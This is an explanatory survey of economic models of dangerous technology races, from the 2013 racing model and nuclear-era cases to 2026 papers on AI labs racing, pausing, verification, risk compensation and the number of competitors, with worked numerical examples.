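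Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The launch of Sputnik showed that the race was close. The United States hurried its own delayed project, which failed a test in December, and put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

From 1971, South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, before it dismantled them. No rival raced against it, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to outsiders not knowing how far the programme had got.

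Most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil could build weapons but have not tried to race. North Korea has raced, which is attributed to its high enmity.

These cases illustrate what the model's situations might look like in practice, and the first two show leaders changing course because of what they believed about a rival. But the cases are weak evidence that the model is correct. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each cell of the table and did not test the model on a wider set of races, so we can't tell how many races it would fit badly. Several things also changed at once in each case, and enmity is flexible enough to explain an exception such as North Korea after the fact.

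Some of the cases also fit the rules poorly. In the missile race, both sides were largely competing to build more of a weapon they already had, which the paper distinguishes from racing for a new technology. The evidence for risk is mostly how fast states built things, not how many precautions they dropped. Teams in the 2013 model cannot lie about their capabilities, but Khrushchev's bluff was central to the missile race. South Africa was decades behind the superpowers, so it is a strange example of a small gap with a capable leader.

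The missile case also changed between versions. In the August 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed their missiles more slowly. In the journal version, they wrote that these leaders exaggerated their arsenal to persuade the United States to give up. Both readings are reasonable, but if the model can fit both, the case does little to test it.

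A fifth example, the development of the atomic bomb, concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would improve a country's chances, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast quite accurately when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project rose to 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. The United States carried out the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

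Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in m that led to more risk-taking. The sequence fits, but the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would have raised its enmity towards Germany at about the same time. The bomb's developers could also change their plans as they learned more about their chances, whereas teams in the model choose only once.

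## 2022 to 2026: races that unfold over time

Later models drop the 2013 model's assumption that all teams choose once and at the same time. Teams can wait until they understand the technology better, or respond when a rival slows down. This changes two of the 2013 conclusions. A larger lead no longer always makes the race safer, and some kinds of information about a rival make disaster less likely.

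### Deploy now or wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete over a series of periods to be the first to use a risky technology, such as a new AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels.

1. Each state waits or deploys a version of the technology. At level 1 it has only a basic version, and at level 2 it can choose between the basic version and an advanced one.
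2. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. The state with the more advanced version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster, and a coin toss settles the order if the versions are the same.
3. If the race is still going, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the 2013 model (0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster), so enmity means the same as before.

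Knowledge makes any given version safer. A state at level 2 takes less risk in deploying the basic version than a state at level 1 does, because it has had longer to learn what can go wrong. But a state's rival may win while it waits.

### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In one case that Stafford and colleagues graph, each state has a 1% chance of progress per period. Deploying a state's most advanced version causes a disaster 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the version one level below. Suppose also that the basic version ends the race, one way or the other, in 14% of attempts.

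| Who deploys the basic version | Wins | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laggard at level 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| A state at level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |

When a laggard's attempt ends the race, it ends in disaster 11 times out of 14, or 79% of the time. This is a terrible gamble, but a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. Defeat costs it e and disaster costs it 1, so it gambles once e is above about 0.79. Solving the whole game with these numbers gives the following chances that the race eventually ends in disaster:

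| Enmity (e) | One state at level 2, the other at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At e = 0.1, both states wait until one has mastered the technology. At e = 0.5, the leader deploys the basic version and the laggard stays out. At e = 0.9, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes six times as dangerous as a tie. If the laggard caught up, it would deploy the same basic version at a tenth of the danger.

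The 2013 formula for public information gives the opposite result. With e = 0.9, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 89% to 44%, and a lead of 0.9 or more removes it. In that model, a laggard is harmless once it is too far behind to win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that deploys can end the race at any time, including by accident. The leader may also hurry, since winning quickly is one way to prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

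A very large lead is safe in both models. If the laggard's basic version won only 1% of the time instead of 3%, a laggard with e = 0.9 would wait, and the risk would fall back to about 8%. A laggard is dangerous when it is capable enough to have some chance of winning and hostile enough to take it. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is close enough to keep trying but can win only by cutting corners.

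They find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk. But where a race has several equilibria, they report the one with the least risk, so their figures describe the best case. They also fix the speed of progress, so a state can't respond to falling behind by putting more effort into research.

Stafford and colleagues caution against helping laggards catch up, though the result might seem to support it, because help can also turn a laggard with no hope of winning into a dangerous one. Lower enmity never raises the risk in their model, so they suggest that building trust or discouraging both sides from deploying may be better.

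### Safer technology, bolder use

Making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise not have deployed. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In another of their examples, e is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance of progress per period, and one state starts ahead. They vary the chance of disaster from each deployment of a state's most advanced version.

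If that chance is 22%, both states wait while one is ahead, and if the other catches up, they deploy only the basic version. The race then ends in disaster 3.7% of the time. If safety research cuts the chance to 16%, both states deploy the most advanced version they have from the start, and the overall risk rises to 17%. Even if research cut the chance to 5%, the overall risk would be 5.3%, still above the original 3.7%.

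This does not happen when enmity is so high that states already use their most dangerous versions, in which case safer versions lead to fewer disasters. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on the safety of less powerful versions so that states choose those instead.

In the 2013 model, by contrast, precautions that slow a team down less always help or make no difference, since they have the same effect as a larger µ. They reduce what a team gains by being careless, whereas a safer version of the most dangerous weapon reduces what it loses by being careless.

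### Stopping for good

The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait for a safe technology that will eventually arrive. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which no such technology is coming and the danger ends only when everyone stops. They begin with a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

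Two firms start with equal technology and advance it at the same constant speed until they stop, after which they cannot restart. While either firm is still advancing, both face a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. (A hazard of 0.2 per year means a chance of about 2% over the next tenth of a year.) The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and this loss of profit takes the place of enmity.

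Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another moment. Continuing raises all its future profits by a small percentage but puts all of them at risk. The firm should therefore continue as long as its profits would grow at a rate higher than λ.

#### The floor and the ceiling

In the main example, a firm with technology x earns exp(0.3x) times its share of the market. The share follows the logistic formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for the chance of winning, with decisiveness set to 1 and the gap in technology replacing the gap in scores. The hazard is 0.2 × exp(0.4x), where x is the leading firm's technology. We can measure technology in years of development.

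If the firms are level, a firm that edges ahead gains 0.3 from better technology and 0.5 from the customers it takes, so its profits grow at a rate of 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 when exp(0.4x) = 4, at x = 3.47. No equilibrium goes beyond this point if each firm sees at once when the other stops.

The proof works backwards from the ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm that is still advancing after its rival has stopped will stop immediately, because continuing alone is no longer worth the danger. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. If it continues, it will do worse than by stopping, even in the best case, where its rival stands still. Both firms therefore stop, and the same argument works for more than two firms.

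The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the start. The further ahead a firm is, the fewer customers it has left to take, so its profits grow at a rate of only 0.3 + 1/(exp(x) + 1), which equals the hazard at x = 1.91. A real rival is at least as advanced as one stuck at the start, which makes carrying on at least as attractive. The last firm to stop will therefore go at least as far as the floor. The firms also can't both stop at the same moment before the floor, because each would gain by going on a little longer than the other.

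The integral of the hazard up to x is H = 0.5 × (exp(0.4x) − 1), and the chance of a disaster by that point is 1 − exp(−H).

| Where development stops | Technology (x) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the firms | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

The first row shows what the firms would choose under a binding agreement. When both advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so profits grow at a rate of only 0.3, and the firms would stop when the hazard reaches that rate. If the market always split evenly, the floor and the ceiling would also be at 1.01, so the rest of the danger comes from competition for customers.

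Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before it. In this example, if one firm is the one to stop first, it continues to the ceiling and the other stops with it. So perfect information about stopping limits the race, but the limit may still be very dangerous.

Risk compensation occurs here too. If safety research halved the hazard at every level of technology, the ceiling would rise to 5.2 and the chance of disaster at the ceiling would increase from 78% to 83%.

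### When news of a stop travels slowly

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If the news instead arrives after a random delay, at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and a disaster can still happen.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a simpler race. A firm's profits grow at rate α while it advances and shrink at rate β while its rival does. The hazard λ is constant and greater than α, so the ceiling is zero. If the firms could see each other stop, they would both stop at the start.

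With a discount rate of r, and measured in years of current profit, the two options for a firm whose rival will race until it hears of a stop are worth:

- race for ever: 1/(r + λ − α + β)
- stop now: (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

Stopping is better if ω is greater than rα/(λ − α + β). Below that rate, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm continues because the other does, and a constant hazard then makes a disaster certain. Both firms stopping at once is also still an equilibrium, so a disaster is possible but not inevitable when news arrives slowly.

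With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing is worth 1.18 and the critical rate is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years in a race that lasts only one year on average before disaster. At the critical rate, the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, yet stopping is still as good as racing because a future in which both firms have stopped is worth 10. With r = 0.5, the critical average delay would be 3 years. Slow detection alone therefore explains endless racing only if firms care little about the future or news is very slow.

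A more dangerous technology makes the problem easier, because a higher λ lowers the critical rate. In contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when firms race to build artificial general intelligence, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether they deploy or delay, because the winner takes nearly everything. A larger catastrophe only adds cases in which firms deploy at an expected loss. The disagreement depends largely on whether restraint by one firm can lead to restraint by the other.

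When detection is faster than the critical rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the simple race. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may hold out for a while. With fast detection, a firm gains little by outlasting its rival, but the shared danger of waiting is not small, so the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

### Doubt that a rival will ever stop

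A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a firm that sincerely believed the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. This example keeps the numbers above, with an average detection lag of 2 years (ω = 0.5).

A rational firm's choice depends on what it expects from a rational rival. If it expects the rival to stop right now, it can stop as well, or it can race on and stop only when it has confirmation. Against a rival that has stopped, checking first is worth (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω), or 5.45, compared with 10 for stopping together. If it expects the rival to race until it hears of a stop, it can stop first, which is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational, or race for ever. Stopping next to a crazy rival is worth only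 0.74. Weighting these values by trust gives:

| Trust | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 15% | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 3.06 | 2.25 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

At 5%, trust is so low that even a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now would rather wait for confirmation. Since both wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

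At 15%, trust is intermediate. Stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting for confirmation is worth less. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm wants to stop first. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so publicly setting a date for a joint stop could change it.

Trust of 25% counts as high. At this level, stopping first is better than racing for ever, so there is no longer any equilibrium in which both firms are certain to race for ever. The chance that two rational firms race until disaster is at most 40%, and this limit falls to about 4% when trust is 50%.

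Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But firms also lose less by waiting for confirmation, which tempts them not to stop together. The next table shows how the boundaries move.

| Average detection lag | Trust is low below | Trust is high above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 years | 10.9% | 12.6% |
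| 0.5 years | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Two firms with a trust of 8.3% could stop together if the lag were 4 years. With a lag of 2 or 1.25 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of half a year, stopping first becomes worthwhile and disaster is no longer certain. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none, but only for firms that are already very suspicious of each other. If trust is below 4.7%, no speed of detection is enough.

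These percentages look low because, in this example, a safe future is worth so much more than a race. They are not estimates of how much trust real firms need.

### Pausing and restarting

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop permanently but cannot slow down. A second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), lets firms pause and restart whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed v, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard is zero as long as the leading firm's technology stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Firms that "pace" advance exactly as fast as safety research.

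In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with safety research then face one of three situations:

- If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, because the extra growth is worth the danger even when both firms race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
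- If λ is above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to v = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3, which previously could only produce racing, now rules it out. Faster safety research supports restraint here because firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace.

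The size of the lead matters in this model too. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. A leader that wants a lasting slowdown may have to hold back until its rival catches up, and it will do so only if technology isn't already too far ahead of safety. Otherwise it prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

### A rival's capability and a rival's restraint

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that a state racing towards superintelligence will skimp on safety if it knows too much about a rival's progress. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms trust each other to be rational, seeing more of a rival limits the race. The two views can both be right because they concern different information.

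In the 2013 game, the uncertainty is about capability. A team that learns it is slightly behind can use this knowledge to overtake its rival. It can't respond to a rival's caution by being more careful itself, because all teams have chosen their precautions before anyone can observe them.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and move at the same known speed, so each knows exactly how advanced an active rival is. The uncertainty is about whether the rival has stopped. Finding out can't reveal an unexpected weakness to exploit, but it lets one firm's restraint lead to the other's. Each paper varies a kind of information that the other leaves out.

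In principle, then, firms or states could share one kind of information without the other. An inspector might confirm that a company had halted its training runs without revealing how good its existing models were. This would keep capabilities secret, which helps in some versions of the 2013 game, while still providing the information that makes stopping worthwhile.

The separation no longer holds when a better system is the only evidence that a rival has been racing. Fudenberg and Koh examine this case in their second model, where each firm can hide its newest technology for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then leave the agreed pace and build a lead before its rival notices. Secrecy about capabilities does the most harm when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. With r = 3 and the first set of values above (α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5), pacing can survive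 a hiding time of up to 0.61 if the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. If the hazard is 1 or more, pacing can survive any hiding time.

Detection also has to leave enough time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates this window as the time needed to catch up minus the delay in implementing a response. If the window closes, even a firm that learns of a secret advance immediately can do little about it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. Inspections that work well for years could therefore fail when a competitor is close to winning.

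## 2026: more competitors, entry and market structure

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually increases the danger, although it can sometimes make the race safer when teams have private information. The model fixes the number of teams in advance and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Economists have since studied firms that divide limited resources, decide when to enter, or endanger everyone even if they lose. Most still find that more competitors raise the risk, but the result depends on who can cause a disaster and how much the competitors mind losing.

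### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. They report these results:

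- If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.
- There is a critical number of firms. Below it, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the value is negative, and they race anyway.
- Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. They make it safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it.

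Dziuda explains the second result in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that stays out of the race suffers just as much from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A small example shows how all this can happen, using payoffs and formulas that are chosen for illustration and do not come from the paper. A firm gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if a rival succeeds safely, and −1 if there is a disaster, which corresponds to e = 0.5 on the 2013 scale. It also gets 0 if nobody builds AI, an outcome the 2013 payoffs leave out. Each firm puts a share s of its resources into safety and the rest into speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. It reaches AGI at a rate of k(1 − s) per year, where k measures its resources, and it discounts the future at rate r.

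If all n firms choose the same s, each expects

U = k(1 − s)[1 − (n + 1)(1 − s)] / [r + nk(1 − s)].

The square bracket in the numerator adds a firm's payoff from winning to its payoffs from wins by its n − 1 rivals. A firm moves resources into speed until the gain from a slightly higher arrival rate, 1 − 4(1 − s), equals U, the value of the race it would cut short. At the critical number of firms, U is 0, so 1 − s must be 1/4. The bracket must also be 0, which requires n = 3.

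The next table uses r = 0.1 and gives the chance that AGI causes a disaster when it arrives.

| Firms | Risk if k = 0.1 | Risk if k = 1 | Average value of AGI to a firm (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −0.12 |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% | −0.22 |

Resources have opposite effects in the first and third rows because speed both improves a firm's chance of being first and brings AGI forward for everyone. When all firms are rich, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the second effect matters less. Two firms gain from AGI on average and spend on speed partly to get it sooner. Extra resources weaken that reason, so they shift towards safety. Five firms lose from AGI on average and hold back on speed partly to delay it. Extra resources weaken that reason too, so they shift towards speed. With three firms, the timing of AGI makes no difference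 to them, so extra resources don't change how they divide their budgets.

In the race between five firms with k = 0.1, each firm has an expected payoff of −0.07. All of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out while the others carried on as before would have an expected payoff of −0.14. In this example, an outsider with the same resources gains by joining however many firms are already racing, so only the cost of entry can keep the number of firms below the critical value.

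#### Fewer firms, richer firms

Limiting computing power is a common proposal for slowing AI development. In this model it slows the race, but with few firms it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda therefore suggests pairing limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. This goes further than the 2013 advice to encourage mergers, which does not cover the resources the merged team should have.

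UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can sometimes benefit from a binding promise to be more careful, because its competitors respond by slowing down. In the same example, with two firms and k = 1, each firm puts 21.4% of its resources into speed and expects a payoff of 0.146. If one firm binds itself to 19%, the other cuts its share to 20.7%, and their expected payoffs rise to 0.151 and 0.171 respectively. But if the first firm binds itself to 10%, its expected payoff falls to 0.124.

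A government-backed project that puts safety first could similarly make private firms more cautious. Because it would add a careful competitor, the number of teams alone would be a misleading guide to its effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of pressure to sacrifice safety.

### If any competitor can cause the disaster

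Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser technology is stronger, and a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power m, so m again measures decisiveness. A catastrophe occurs if any player exceeds some unknown level of looseness, so the risk depends only on the loosest player. A stricter player gives up strength without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all players that care at all about winning choose the same level.

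That level depends on the player that most wants to win, so one team with high enmity can make the whole race reckless even if all the others would accept defeat calmly. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity. Polborn uses this as an example of a player unwilling to take such a risk to win, which corresponds to e = 0. In the model, such a player gains nothing by relaxing its precautions, even if a rival has already done so.

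We can write the incentive to loosen restraints with the 2013 payoffs. When n players are equally loose, a player that loosens its technology by 1% raises its chance of winning by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points. This is largest for two players, because in a crowd a small advantage rarely decides who wins. What the player puts at risk is its expected payoff if no catastrophe happens, which is 1 − e(n − 1)/n. Dividing the gain, e times the first expression, by the second gives

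m(n − 1)e / (n[n − (n − 1)e]).

Players have no reason to loosen a little more once another 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least this percentage. The larger the number, the more danger they tolerate. For m = 1 it takes these values:

| Enmity (e) | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
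| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The claim that two is the worst number of players holds only if enmity (e) is at most 0.5. The prize also has to be fairly small compared with the catastrophe, a condition Polborn mentions in the analysis but not in the abstract. At e = 1, more players always add to the pressure, as more teams do in the 2013 game without information.

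The two models differ at low enmity because they treat careless losers differently. In the 2013 model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, so it risks less by being careless when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, a careless team endangers itself whether or not it wins, so having more rivals does not weaken its reason for caution in the same way. However, the formula covers only small changes, and the worst outcome is also always possible, because no player gains by keeping any restraint if everyone else has dropped all of theirs.

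### Waiting for a rival to go first

More competition can also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI system, which may be unsafe, now or later. If a firm deploys in the first period, everyone learns whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that gives a less certain answer. The first firm to deploy gets a larger market share. The firms' systems tend to have the same flaws because developers use similar methods.

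This creates two opposite problems. A firm may deploy too early to avoid losing customers, or hold back so that its rival takes the risk of finding out whether the system is safe. In a simplified example of each, with illustrative numbers, both firms have identical technology. If a system is safe, each firm that deploys it earns 1 in the first period, and the two firms share 2 in the second. If it is unsafe, a firm that deploys it pays a fine and the system is then withdrawn.

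| | Early deployment | Waiting for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology is unsafe | 20% | 40% |
| Fine | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second-period earnings of the first and second to deploy | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Beta test | Perfect | Useless |
| Expected payoffs if both wait | 0.80 each | 0 each |
| Expected payoffs if one deploys and the other waits | 1.08 and 0.32 | −0.14 and 0.54 |
| Expected payoffs if both deploy | 0.60 each | −0.20 each |

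In the first column, the firms would do best if both waited for the test. But each gains by deploying first, and each would rather deploy than be left behind, so both deploy and end up with 0.60. In the second column, the firms would earn 0.40 between them if one deployed. Neither does, because the first to deploy would bear all the risk while its rival got most of the benefit.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the outcome changes as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. At low risk, the firms may deploy too early. At higher risk, fewer firms deploy than would maximise their joint profit. At very high risk, no firm deploys in the first period, and competition makes no difference.

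Firms are more likely to deploy early when their technology is similar. If a firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so there will be a competitor to take customers from. Sometimes there are two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by "fear of missing out". This race can arise when a firm would learn more from a beta test than from watching its rival, because it then learns little by letting the rival go first but still loses customers.

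Holding back can hurt the firms without hurting society, because the fines cover only part of the harm from an unsafe system. When that harm is large, society is usually better off if both firms wait. Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability so that firms properly account for the harm, and reducing both the advantage of being first and the similarity between systems. They doubt that governments can do much about the last two, and think direct regulation may be justified. The firms in their model can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. Learning by deploying would be much worse if the technology could not be withdrawn.

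### A race through the takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which lasts from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on research into more capable systems. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

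Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A slower lab spends more months exposed to danger but knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth B and one wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each lab's chance of winning the prize follows the logistic rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, with arrival dates in place of scores. A head start of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(m). Gan sets m at 0.075 per month, so a head start of a year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

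#### Why the labs don't slow down

Let V be how much the total hazard falls when all labs delay by one more month. Reducing the hazard by 0.01 lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

Under a common rule, all labs arrive together and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The labs lose only the monthly discount rate, r, from a month's delay, so the best rule for them slows them until V = r.

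A lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of the danger, or V/n. It pays r for the delay and also loses some of its chance of winning. With π = Π/(Π + nB), the prize's share of everything at stake, that loss is m(n − 1)π/n per month. The lab stops slowing down when V/n equals the sum of the two costs, which gives

V = nr + m(n − 1)π.

For three labs with r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. So a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it does 33 times as much good as the common rule would require. The results are:

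| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but the prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan's inputs are assumed scenario values, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and chooses m to make this an equilibrium. The first row is therefore an assumption, and the other three rows are the model's results.

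A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop. The labs still finish in 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level by then. If a slowdown also reduced investment in chips, the takeoff would last longer.

If the assumed risk from racing is 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap between the two risks is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10%, though these don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the assumed racing risk is below about 11.8%, no value of m makes the labs choose the assumed 50%.

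Gan attributes most of the gap in the baseline to the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. But if each lab first has to account for all the danger it creates, removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39%. Because the two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25%.

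#### Adding labs

The effect of another lab on the risk depends on whether it adds new hazard. Gan's main version holds the total hazard fixed for any given research share, so each of n labs contributes 1/n of it. Another lab then affects the risk only through incentives, because each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from.

In the alternative version, every lab adds the same hazard as each of the original three. The last column below gives the values from Gan's formula for this case.

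| Labs | V needed to accept delay, total hazard fixed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | V needed, hazard fixed per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

With four labs, the main version reaches its limit, because 5% of computing power is reserved for safety and research takes everything else.

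In the alternative version, the pressure to race is greatest with three labs. With more than three, each lab's chance of winning the prize becomes so small that speed is worth less to it, much as in Polborn's model. Five labs need the same V as two, so each chooses the same research share, but together they create two and a half times as much hazard. Gan finds that the total risk rises with every added lab from one to five, though this is a numerical result for the chosen values and nobody has proved it in general.

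In both versions, a new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool, which better describes splitting up an existing company. Both approaches find that more labs mean more risk, so this finding does not depend on where a new competitor gets its resources.

### Publishing everything

Gan also considers what happens if every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. The labs then share a single frontier and reach each capability level together, so working faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also changes everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the lab gives the two the same relative weight as they have under a common rule. The condition becomes V = r, and the labs choose the same slow pace as under the common rule without agreeing on speed.

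This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information because publishing know-how is different from revealing capability levels. A lab that announces its test results but keeps its methods secret shows its rivals how far they have to go. In the 2013 game, that knowledge tempts a team that is slightly behind to overtake. When all findings are public, extra speed benefits every lab equally, so no lab can gain a lead.

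Publishing know-how only once could still make the race more dangerous. Weaker labs would catch up, which lowers µ in the 2013 model, and each lab would keep its later discoveries to itself. The result holds only if labs publish continually and immediately. With m = 0.075, even a six-month delay could multiply the publishing lab's odds of winning by about 1.6.

Gan admits that real releases fall short in other ways too, since labs keep some research private and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so it leaves out harm that outsiders might do with published findings. The result shows what removes the incentive to race, but it doesn't establish that labs should publish everything.

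### Voluntary restraint and the White House Accord

If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace of 0.06%, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

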